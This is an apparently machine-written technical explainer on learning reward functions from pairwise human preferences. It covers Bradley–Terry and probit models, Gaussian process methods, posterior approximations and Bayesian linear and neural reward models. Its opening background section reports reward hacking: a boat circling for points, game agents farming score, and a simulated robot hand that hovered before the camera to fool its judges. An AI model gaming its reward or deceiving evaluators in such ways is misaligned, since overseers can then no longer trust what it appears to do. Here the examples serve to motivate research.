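# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preferences with Gaussian Processes and Other Bayesian Models

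## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person wants from their choices between options. A program shows the person two options, such as two ways for a robot to carry a cup or two answers to the same question, and the person picks the better one. The program uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, which gives each behaviour or response a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The estimate is called a reward model, and a second program can search for behaviour that scores well on it.

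Most reward models are a single estimate of the reward function. Probabilistic ones keep a distribution over many possible reward functions, weighted by how well each explains the person's answers. When the likely functions agree on an option's reward, the answers have mostly determined it, but further questions could help when the functions disagree. The Gaussian process, a much-studied example, is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

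### Why reward functions are hard to write

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Someone has to supply that reward. In chess, it can be a point for winning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. For these tasks, the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function.

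Designers therefore fall back on proxies, and agents exploit the differences between the proxy and the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

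Rewarding an agent only for the true goal often doesn't work. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dungeon game NetHack, in which winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train agents on the game score instead, but in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. The paper also describes StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damaging enemy units, so they let the enemy's shields recover and then damaged them again.

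Experts mostly design reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from the researchers behind eight publications, and all eight had adjusted their rewards this way until the car drove acceptably. Language models can now do much of this work, and the rewards they write often beat human ones on benchmarks, but policies that score well can still behave in ways people don't want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters (two of the researchers) judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

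### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations of what the machine should do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) names four weaknesses of this approach. Many different reward functions fit the same demonstrations, good demonstrations may not exist, the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. As an example of the last weakness, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. The paper adds that a robot arm with many joints is hard to operate by hand.

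Scoring a clip doesn't require skill at the task, but it does require consistency. Someone who gives a clip 6 out of 10 is using a standard that tends to shift with what else they have been watching. Someone comparing two clips can judge each against the other, since both are on the screen. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison.

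According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), preferences arguably contain less information than rewards, because anyone who has the rewards can work out the preferences. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that with so little information in each label, a reward model can easily attribute a preference to the wrong feature of the behaviour. Comparisons are also limited by the judge's abilities. Dharna and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments of video clips, learned to appear to grasp an object by hovering between it and the camera.

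### From rewards to choice probabilities

To learn from choices, a program needs a preference likelihood, which is an assumed probability that a person picks one option over another, given the rewards of both. The two standard likelihoods are far older than reinforcement learning.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. A specimen of handwriting evokes an impression of excellence that fluctuates, and the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. In Thurstone's simplest case the impressions are independent and normally distributed around the true values, all with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between two of them then has standard deviation √2·σ, which gives the probit model:

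P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / (√2·σ) )

Here r is the reward and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Thurstone inverted the formula to turn observed proportions into distances. Two specimens that split the judgments 76 to 24 are about one σ apart.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed their model in 1952. Each option has a positive worth π, and its chance of winning is its share of the two worths, π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Taking the reward to be the logarithm of the worth turns this into the logistic function of the reward difference:

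P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) repeats an example from the original paper, in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets and each compared every pair of diets five times. For the second judge, the fitted worths of the first and third diets were 0.532 and 0.168, so the model predicts that this judge prefers the first diet over the third 76 percent of the time. The second judge chose the first diet in 7 of its 10 comparisons, but the first judge chose it in only 1.

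The table shows how a reward gap becomes a probability. The probit column uses σ = 1.2, which puts the two models on nearly the same scale.

| Reward gap r(A) − r(B) | Bradley–Terry | Probit (σ = 1.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the fitted Bradley–Terry and probit models are usually very similar in practice. They differ more when the gap in reward between the two options is large. At a gap of 4, the Bradley–Terry model gives about twice the probability that the person prefers the lower-reward option, so such an answer shifts the probit estimate more.

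Both formulas depend only on the difference between two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot reveal the constant. Thurstone dealt with this by choosing one specimen as the zero point. Bıyık and colleagues likewise fix the reward of one arbitrary point at zero, and Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards so that they average zero. A reward of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the reward of another option.

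### Prior, posterior and two kinds of uncertainty

A probabilistic reward model begins with a prior, the distribution over reward functions before any answers arrive. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the distribution after them:

posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × P(answers | r)

The last factor is the preference likelihood, multiplied over all the comparisons. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. A reward function gains weight if it made the person's answers probable.

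Suppose a robot can carry a cup slowly or fast, and only two reward functions are possible. One gives slow 2 more units of reward than fast, and the other reverses this. Each has a prior probability of 50 percent. The person picks slow. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that answer had probability 0.88 if the first reward function is correct and 0.12 if the second is, so the posterior probability of the first is 88 percent. A second answer of "slow" would raise this to 98 percent. If the second answer were "fast" instead, it would return to 50 percent, because any single answer could be a mistake under this model.

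Before the first answer, the forecast of the person's choice was 50–50. The forecast would also be 50–50 for a different person whose thousands of past answers show that they like slow and fast equally. The first forecast reflects uncertainty about the reward, called epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The second reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the answers that remains even when the reward is known. One answer of "slow" moves the first forecast to 79 percent and leaves the second at 50–50. A program that asks about every pair with a forecast near 50–50 will therefore ask some questions about pairs between which the person is indifferent. The method in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) has a separate term for each kind of uncertainty in its forecasts.

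### What the reward model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons and trains a system to score well on it. In Christiano and colleagues' version, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns from the predicted rewards, the program sends pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to a person to compare, and the program refits the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers so far. The clips lasted one or two seconds. The tasks involved simulated robots and Atari games, and the experiments with real people took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time per task. For a language model, people compare written responses to a prompt, and training makes responses with a high predicted reward more likely.

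Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without further training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This favours overrated responses as well as good ones. If all n responses were equally good and the scores had independent normal errors, the winner's score would be too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average with n = 10, and by 2.5 with n = 100.

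A single best-fit reward model does not show this. It is the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable, sometimes with a penalty for extreme values. It assigns a number to every response, even those unlike anything a person has judged. In the cup example, the best fit after one answer is that slow is better by 2 units. The posterior still assigns a 12 percent probability to the opposite, which is a reason to ask again before acting on the answer.

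For most models, researchers can't compute the posterior exactly, so they approximate it or train an ensemble (several reward models with different random starts or data) and use the models' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues chose their questions by this disagreement and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. The posterior also depends on the assumed preference likelihood. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that incorrect assumptions about how people decide can impair the inference. Under such assumptions, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward function.

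### A short history

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had developed the Bradley–Terry model for chess players by 1928, as Hamilton and colleagues recount, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. For decades, such models rated a fixed list of items. Chu and Ghahramani's 2005 Gaussian process method learned a reward over the items' features, so it could predict choices between items nobody had compared. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations. Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a program that learned rewards for robots from comparisons it selected, and Christiano and colleagues applied learning from comparisons to deep neural networks. RLHF for language models followed, generally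 with one fitted network as the reward model. Work on Gaussian process methods has also continued. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) presents nine models for different kinds of preference and choice data.

### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof can give an upper bound on the number of labels a method needs for any problem that meets the stated assumptions, but it cannot show whether people meet those assumptions.

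Simulated users, programs that answer comparisons in place of a person, let researchers measure error exactly because the true reward is known. They are also cheap and avoid the delays and unreliable answers that come with human subjects, which Kaufmann and colleagues suggest is why so many studies use them. But the test is circular when the synthetic answers are drawn from the method's own model of the user, as they were for an early Bayesian method by Aaron Wilson and colleagues in 2012. Such an experiment can show that the inference works when the model is right, but it cannot reveal misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed preference likelihood and how people really answer.

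In experiments with real users, the true reward is hidden, so researchers check whether the reward model predicts choices it was not fitted to, or whether people like the resulting behaviour. These experiments often have few participants. Language-model experiments test the methods on long texts and large networks, where a posterior is hardest to approximate. Many of them use another reward model or a language model as the judge, so their results apply to people only to the extent that the judge's choices match people's choices.

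Researchers can also measure how consistent annotators are by giving the same person the same pair twice or giving several people the same pair. The models themselves predict some disagreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing two options whose rewards differ by 1 gives the same answer twice only 61 percent of the time. A low repeat rate is therefore compatible with a stable reward function, and a better test is whether reversals become rarer as the reward gap grows, at the rate the formula predicts.

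## The Gaussian process preference model, step by step

Chu and Ghahramani combined a Gaussian process prior with the probit model. The prior allows the reward to be almost any smooth function of the options' features, so a designer doesn't have to assume, for instance, that reward rises in proportion to speed. The reward of an option x is usually written as f(x).

Suppose a robot can carry a cup at three equally spaced speeds: C (slow), A (medium) and B (fast). A person watches A and B and picks A. Nobody has judged C. The model uses this one answer to estimate the reward for all three speeds, with uncertainty for each estimate.

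### The prior and the kernel

A Gaussian process prior consists of a mean and a kernel. Chu and Ghahramani set the mean to zero for every option, since nothing favours one option before the first answer. Their kernel gives the covariance of two rewards from the distance between the options' features:

k(x, y) = exp( −(κ/2) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Every reward has a prior variance of 1, and the covariance between two rewards falls towards zero as their options become less alike. The parameter κ sets how quickly it falls. Many papers instead use the lengthscale 1/√κ, the distance at which the covariance is 0.61.

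In the example, let κ be such that neighbouring speeds have a covariance of 0.5. C and B are twice as far apart, so the squared distance is four times as large and their covariance is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. These numbers form the covariance matrix K:

| | C | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1 |

If f is the list of the three rewards, its prior density is proportional to exp(−½ fᵀK⁻¹f). The density is higher when similar options have similar rewards.

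The kernel also determines how large a reward gap is likely to be. The variance of f(A) − f(B) is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. For the more distant pair C and B, it is 1.875.

### The likelihood

Chu and Ghahramani start from a person who never errs, so that the option with the higher reward wins with probability 1. They then add normal noise with standard deviation σ to both rewards, as Thurstone did, so the winner v beats the loser u with probability Φ(z), where

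z = (f(v) − f(u)) / (√2·σ)

In the example, the comparison noise, √2·σ, is 1, so the probability of the observed answer is Φ(f(A) − f(B)). For several answers, the model multiplies their probabilities. Researchers still use this likelihood, for instance in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026).

Multiplying the probabilities of the comparisons assumes that the noise in each one is independent, but some noise affects an option the same way every time it is compared. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate a person choosing between room temperatures. They add one random error to the appeal of each temperature, such as a draught might cause, and keep it the same in every comparison involving that temperature. After 80 comparisons, the standard model had fitted these errors as part of the reward, and its uncertainty estimates were too small. A version with one persistent noise term per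 option came much closer to the true curve. The two versions are equivalent if each option appears in only one comparison.

The same prior also works with other likelihoods. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) describes a model in which people state how strongly they prefer an option on a bounded scale. On synthetic data, this model learned faster than the yes-or-no version, even with noisy answers.

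### A posterior that is not normal

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior:

P(f | answers) ∝ exp(−½ fᵀK⁻¹f) × Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(zₘ)

Φ is an S-shaped curve, so the product is not normal and the posterior is not a Gaussian process. If people instead gave numerical scores with normal noise, every factor would be a bell curve, and the posterior would be another Gaussian process with simple formulas for its mean and covariance.

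In the example, the gap d = f(A) − f(B) has posterior density 2·φ(d)·Φ(d), where φ is the standard normal density. The factor Φ(d) removes most of the left half of the bell curve and leaves the far right almost unchanged, so the posterior is lopsided. The mean of d rises from 0 to 0.564, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.682.

With hundreds of options, computing such averages directly means integrating over hundreds of dimensions. Chu and Ghahramani therefore used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred at its peak.

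### The Laplace approximation

To find the peak, the program minimises the negative logarithm of the posterior:

S(f) = −Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

The first term penalises reward functions that make the answers improbable, and the second penalises rough ones. Chu and Ghahramani proved that S is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. They use Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to S at the current point, moves to the quadratic's minimum and repeats.

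For a single comparison with noise 1, the peak satisfies d = φ(d)/Φ(d). The solution is d = 0.506, with f(A) = 0.253 and f(B) = −0.253.

The spread comes from the curvature at the peak. Let W be the matrix of second derivatives of −Σ ln Φ(zₖ). The approximate posterior covariance is then

(K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹

K⁻¹ is the precision (inverse covariance) of the prior, and W is the precision that the answers add. Each comparison changes four entries of W. It adds an amount w to the diagonal entries of the two options and subtracts w from the two entries that link them, where

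w = h·(h + z) / (2σ²), with h = φ(z)/Φ(z)

An answer that was already nearly certain has a large positive z and a tiny h, so it adds almost nothing. In the example, h and z are both 0.506, and w is 0.512. By symmetry, each 2 × 2 matrix for A and B has only two distinct entries:

| Matrix | A with A, B with B | A with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K | 1 | 0.5 |
| K⁻¹ | 1.333 | −0.667 |
| W | 0.512 | −0.512 |
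| K⁻¹ + W | 1.846 | −1.179 |
| (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ | 0.915 | 0.585 |

From the last row, the variance of the gap is 0.661, close to the exact 0.682. A comparison mostly gives information about the gap, so the gap's variance has fallen by about a third while each reward's variance has fallen by only 8 percent.

### Predicting options nobody has judged

At the peak, each judged option has a weight β, which is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to its reward. The predicted mean reward of any option x, judged or not, is a sum over the judged ones:

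mean of f(x) = Σ βᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

In the example, A has weight 0.506 and B has weight −0.506. C's covariance is 0.5 with A and 0.0625 with B, so its predicted reward is 0.506 × 0.5 − 0.506 × 0.0625 = 0.221. The exact posterior mean is 0.247. C's predicted reward rises because C is more similar to A, which won the comparison, than to B. Its variance only drops from 1 to about 0.94, so C's reward remains almost as uncertain as it was before the comparison.

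To forecast a choice between any two options r and s, Chu and Ghahramani use

P(r preferred to s) = Φ( (μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2σ² + V) )

Here μ is a predicted mean and V is the posterior variance of f(r) − f(s). V is the epistemic part of the uncertainty and 2σ² is the aleatoric part. Both pull the forecast towards 50 percent. The single answer "A over B" changes the forecasts as follows:

| Next comparison | Before | After (exact) | After (Laplace) |
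| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B again | 50% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| C over B | 50% | 62.8% | 61.6% |
| A over C | 50% | 51.0% | 50.9% |

The choice between C and B has become more predictable although nobody has seen C. The answer is almost useless for choosing between A and C. Houlsby and colleagues expressed this in 2011 with a preference kernel, the covariance between two reward gaps:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′)

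The A–B gap has a covariance of 0.9375 with the C–B gap but only 0.0625 with the A–C gap. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that this kernel turns preference learning into a classification problem in which each data point is a pair of options.

Their temperature example applies the same idea to more data. In its error-free version, the simulated person first answered 19 comparisons, none of which included 18 degrees. The posterior for the gap between 20 and 18 degrees covered both positive and negative values. After 40 comparisons, which still did not include that pair, the model correctly gave a probability close to 1 that the person prefers 20 degrees to 18.

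### Fixing the free constant

Comparisons give no information about a constant added to every reward, so only the zero-mean prior constrains the overall reward level in Chu and Ghahramani's model. The average of f(A) and f(B) has a variance of 0.75 before the answer, and that variance would still be 0.75 after a thousand comparisons of A with B.

Bıyık and colleagues remove this leftover uncertainty by building their condition, f(x̄) = 0 at a reference point x̄, into the kernel:

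k̃(x, y) = k(x, y) − k(x, x̄)·k(y, x̄)

At the reference point, the new variance is 1 − 1 = 0. The new kernel is what the original Gaussian process would have after someone measured f(x̄) and found it to be exactly zero. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this adds no assumption, because subtracting f(x̄) from any reward function doesn't change the preferences it encodes.

That is true of the preferences the model can represent, but the prior probabilities do change. With B as the reference point, the prior variance of f(A) − f(B) falls from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the exact predicted probability that A wins again from 67 percent to 64. With C as the reference point, it is 65 percent. The effect is small here and would vanish if the reference point were far from all the options.

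### Fitting the kernel and the noise

The model still needs values for κ and σ, called its hyperparameters. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values that maximise the evidence, which is the probability of all the observed answers averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation supplies a formula:

evidence ≈ exp(−S(f at the peak)) · |I + KW|^(−½)

Here I is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. Because the formula has derivatives with respect to κ and σ, a program can follow the gradient towards their best values instead of trying a grid of values.

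A single answer cannot help with this choice. By symmetry, its evidence is exactly ½ for any kernel and any noise (the Laplace formula gives 0.496). Repeated questions are informative. Suppose the person compares A with B twice:

| Comparison noise | Evidence if A wins twice | Evidence if A wins, then B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The more the answers contradict one another, the larger the σ that fits them best. However, multiplying all the rewards and σ by the same number changes no prediction, so the answers determine only the ratio of the noise to the spread of the rewards. Chu and Ghahramani's kernel sets the scale by fixing the prior variance at 1.

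The kernel can also have a separate κ for each feature, so the fit can discount features that do not affect the reward. Chu and Ghahramani tested both versions on five datasets of numerical measurements, such as house prices, in which the larger number counted as preferred. With a single κ, the model mispredicted 12 to 18 percent of new pairs. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, mispredicted 13 to 20 percent and was significantly worse on three of the five datasets. Separate values of κ reduced the error on Boston house prices from 12.9 to 10.4 percent, but increased it from 14.4 to 16.6 percent on a chemistry dataset with 27 features and 100 training pairs. A small dataset may not contain enough information to set that many parameters.

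This procedure then treats the fitted values as certain. A fully Bayesian treatment would average over κ and σ as well, but Chu and Ghahramani thought the sampling this requires would take too much computation to be practical.

### The exact posterior and other approximations

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) show in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows asymmetric distributions. The 2005 paper did not have this result.

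In the example, let g be the gap f(A) − f(B) plus the comparison noise. The person picks A exactly when g is positive. Before the person answers, g is normal with variance 1 + 1 = 2. Afterward, it follows the positive half of that bell curve, with mean 1.128. The reward gap contributes half of g's prior variance, so its mean is half of 1.128, or 0.564. The covariance of f(C) with g is 0.4375, so the mean of f(C) is (0.4375/2) × 1.128 = 0.247.

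With m answers there are m such noisy gaps, all of which must be positive. Benavoli and colleagues sample them with an algorithm that passes a random ellipse through the current sample, computes which part of the ellipse satisfies every constraint, and picks a point from that part, so it never has to reject a sample. The samples do not depend on the option being predicted, so the program can reuse them for every new option.

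Besides Laplace's method, expectation propagation and variational methods are common ways to approximate the posterior with a normal distribution. Expectation propagation replaces each Φ factor with a bell curve, then adjusts the curves one at a time so that the approximation's mean and variance match what they would be with the true factor in place of that curve. Variational methods search for the normal distribution closest to the posterior, usually measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the log ratio of the two densities. In the example, the closest normal distribution by this measure has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68.

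All of these work well in the example, but the Laplace approximation becomes much worse if the person is more reliable. The table repeats the calculation with a comparison noise of 0.1:

| Comparison noise | Method | Mean of f(A) − f(B) | Variance | Chance that A wins again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Exact | 0.564 | 0.682 | 66.7% |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.506 | 0.661 | 65.3% |
| 1 | Expectation propagation | 0.564 | 0.682 | 66.8% |
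| 0.1 | Exact | 0.794 | 0.370 | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | Laplace | 0.238 | 0.149 | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | Expectation propagation | 0.794 | 0.370 | 90.1% |

When the noise is small, the posterior over the gap is nearly half a bell curve. It peaks sharply near zero, far to the left of its mean, so the Laplace approximation underestimates both the gap and the uncertainty about it. Expectation propagation estimates the mean and variance accurately, and exactly for a single comparison, but its symmetric curve gives too much probability to a negative gap.

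Larger tests show a similar pattern. For binary classification, Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found that expectation propagation was more accurate than Laplace and gave results surprisingly close to those of long sampling runs. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared more methods, including variational ones, and recommended expectation propagation in almost all cases unless computing time is very short. These results are relevant to the preference model because it classifies pairs, although neither study used preference data.

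Benavoli and colleagues tested preference learning with 45 comparisons among 25 points on a known curve. The exact posterior was strongly skewed, and neither the Laplace approximation nor expectation propagation captured its shape. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023) also finds that normal approximations can mispredict the outcomes of comparisons, and that sampling the exact posterior is more accurate but slow.

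These errors can also lead to poor choices of questions. In a classification experiment by Benavoli and colleagues, each method chose 90 examples to label, one at a time, from each of eight datasets. With the Laplace approximation, accuracy often failed to improve with more labels because the method kept choosing examples it had already labelled. The exact posterior performed best on all eight datasets and clearly beat expectation propagation on six.

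The better methods take longer to run. Benavoli and colleagues timed five of them on classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 data points. Laplace was the fastest, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general-purpose sampler, was the slowest. Above about 2,200 points, their exact sampler was faster than expectation propagation.

Fitting the hyperparameters is harder with the exact posterior because the evidence is then a multivariate normal probability with one dimension per comparison. Accurate methods for computing it handle only a few hundred dimensions. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial therefore uses the Laplace approximation to fit the hyperparameters and exact sampling to make predictions. Bıyık and colleagues use Laplace throughout because it is fast, which matters when a person is waiting for the next question.

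### Cost, features and the choice of kernel

The Laplace approximation has to factorise a matrix with one row per judged option, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options makes it take about eight times as long. Adding comparisons among the same options hardly changes the running time. Chu and Ghahramani showed this with 201 medical documents that experts had graded for relevance. As the training data grew from 100 to 1,000 pairs, their method's running time stayed almost constant, while the support vector machine's grew roughly with the 2.2 power of the number of pairs.

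That advantage disappears when every comparison uses two new options, such as new robot movements or new responses from a language model. N comparisons then involve 2N options, so 100,000 comparisons would need a matrix with 200,000 rows, which takes up about 320 gigabytes at double precision. The exact method and the pairwise classifier use a matrix with one row per comparison, so their computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons even when options recur.

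The number of features is another limit. Bıyık and colleagues describe each robot movement by two to four hand-chosen features, such as speed and distance to the nearest car, and note that the method becomes computationally heavy with many features. Many features also make prediction harder. Two options that differ by one lengthscale in a single feature have a covariance of 0.61, but if they differ by that much in each of ten features, their covariance is 0.007, and an answer about one is almost useless for predicting the other. Longer lengthscales avoid this only if the reward varies slowly.

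Even in the three-option example, changing the lengthscale changes the conclusions when the answer and the noise stay the same. If the lengthscale were half as long, the predicted probability that A wins again would be 73 percent, but C's estimated reward would rise by only 0.03. If it were twice as long, the probability would be 58 percent and C's estimated reward would rise by 0.24. With few answers, the stated uncertainty depends heavily on the kernel, and there is little data for correcting a bad choice with the evidence formula.

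### Sparse approximations and trees

Sparse approximations reduce computation by summarising the reward function through its values at a limited number of inducing points. The program relates each option to these points instead of to every other option. Benavoli and Azzimonti report that such methods, often combined with variational ones, reduce the computation from cubic to linear in the size of the data, and they use a variational approximation to fit a large film-recommendation dataset. But a sparse approximation can miss changes in the reward between inducing points.

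A decision tree can replace the kernel. *DT-PBO* (2025) divides the options into groups by simple rules, such as whether a piece of sushi is oilier than some threshold, and gives each group one reward. To choose a rule, the program looks at the comparisons in which the winner and loser fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and favors rules that put most of the winners on the same side. The group rewards have independent normal priors, and the program uses the same probit likelihood and Laplace approximation as Chu and Ghahramani. It constrains the rewards to sum to zero to remove the free constant.

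The resulting model is easy to read because a person can follow the rules from top to bottom and see which features matter. It also ran 10 to 400 times faster than the Gaussian process methods. In simulated searches for the best option on eight test functions, the tree did better than two Gaussian process methods on three functions with many local bumps. It did worse on two smooth ones and struggled with smooth functions when there were more than about seven features. On real sushi rankings, it predicted choices between unseen items with 88.8 percent accuracy, compared with 89.5 percent for a Gaussian process.

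The tree's uncertainty is less complete, however, because it covers the reward of each group but not the rules that define the groups. Two items in the same group have identical predicted rewards, so the predicted chance of choosing either one over the other is always 50 percent.

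## Linear and neural reward models with uncertainty

A Gaussian process puts a distribution directly on the rewards. The alternative is to write the reward as a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and put the distribution on the weights. Each setting of the weights gives one reward function, so a posterior over weights is also a posterior over reward functions. The formula can be a weighted sum of a few features or a neural network with billions of weights. A program can sample the posterior almost exactly when the formula is short, but has to approximate it for a large network.

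### A linear reward on hand-chosen features

A linear reward multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x) = wᵀφ(x)

For a drive, φ₁ might be the car's average speed and φ₂ its distance to the nearest other car. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) combines this reward with the Bradley–Terry model. The person then picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵀψ)), where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between the two options' features.

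Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so the model limits the length of w to 1. This also limits how reliable the person's choices can be under the model, and that limit depends on the scale of the features. If ψ has length 1, the predicted probability of a choice cannot exceed 73 percent.

They draw samples of w from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, which starts from some weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior density, and accepts any other change with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Over many steps, it visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. To save time, they replace the likelihood with min(1, exp(wᵀψ)) when the person picks A. This equals 1 for all weights that agree with the answer, whether they agree strongly or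 weakly.

Predicting rewards from the samples takes little computation. A program multiplies each sampled w by the features of a new option, and the spread of the results is the uncertainty about that option's reward. Bıyık and colleagues point out that with a Gaussian process, the program has to sample rewards again for each option it considers.

If the answers contain no errors, a linear program can find weights that satisfy all of them without computing a posterior, because each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this method with pairs of imagined behaviours that differ in at most two features.

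### What a linear reward cannot express

Consider the robot with the cup again, with speed as the only feature: −1 for slow (C), 0 for medium (A) and 1 for fast (B). Let the weight have a standard normal prior, and keep the probit model with a comparison noise of 1. The person picks A over B. The linear model and the Gaussian process now give different forecasts:

| Next comparison | Linear reward | Gaussian process |
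| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B again | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| C over B | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| C over A | 66.7% | 49.0% |

In the linear model, going from fast to medium changes the reward by the same amount as going from medium to slow. If the person likes medium best, the answers "medium over fast" and "medium over slow" pull the weight in opposite directions. After thousands of such answers in equal numbers, the posterior concentrates around a weight of zero, which wrongly implies that the person does not care about speed. The small posterior uncertainty does not reveal this mistake.

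Adding the square of the speed as a second feature solves this problem, but the designer has to think of it. Bıyık and colleagues give a harder case, in which a robot plays mini-golf with eight targets worth different amounts. A linear reward might need the distance to every target as a feature to represent every possible preference order, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

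### A Bayesian last layer

A neural network can supply the features instead. The last layer of a reward network usually computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which form an embedding z. With all the earlier layers frozen, the reward is θᵀz, a linear reward on learned features.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this to learn rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. The method first trains a network on tasks that need no preference labels, then freezes it and samples the last layer's weights. A demonstration's reward is the sum of the rewards of its screens, so the method adds up the embeddings once and reuses the total for every proposed θ. It drew 100,000 samples in 5 minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations had to solve the control problem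 again for each proposed reward function.

The Laplace approximation avoids sampling altogether. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language-model rewards, gives the standard version. The weights have a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Training finds the peak of the posterior, and the curvature there is the Hessian matrix

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

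where the sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the winner and loser, and p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The variance of a response's reward is then zᵀH⁻¹z.

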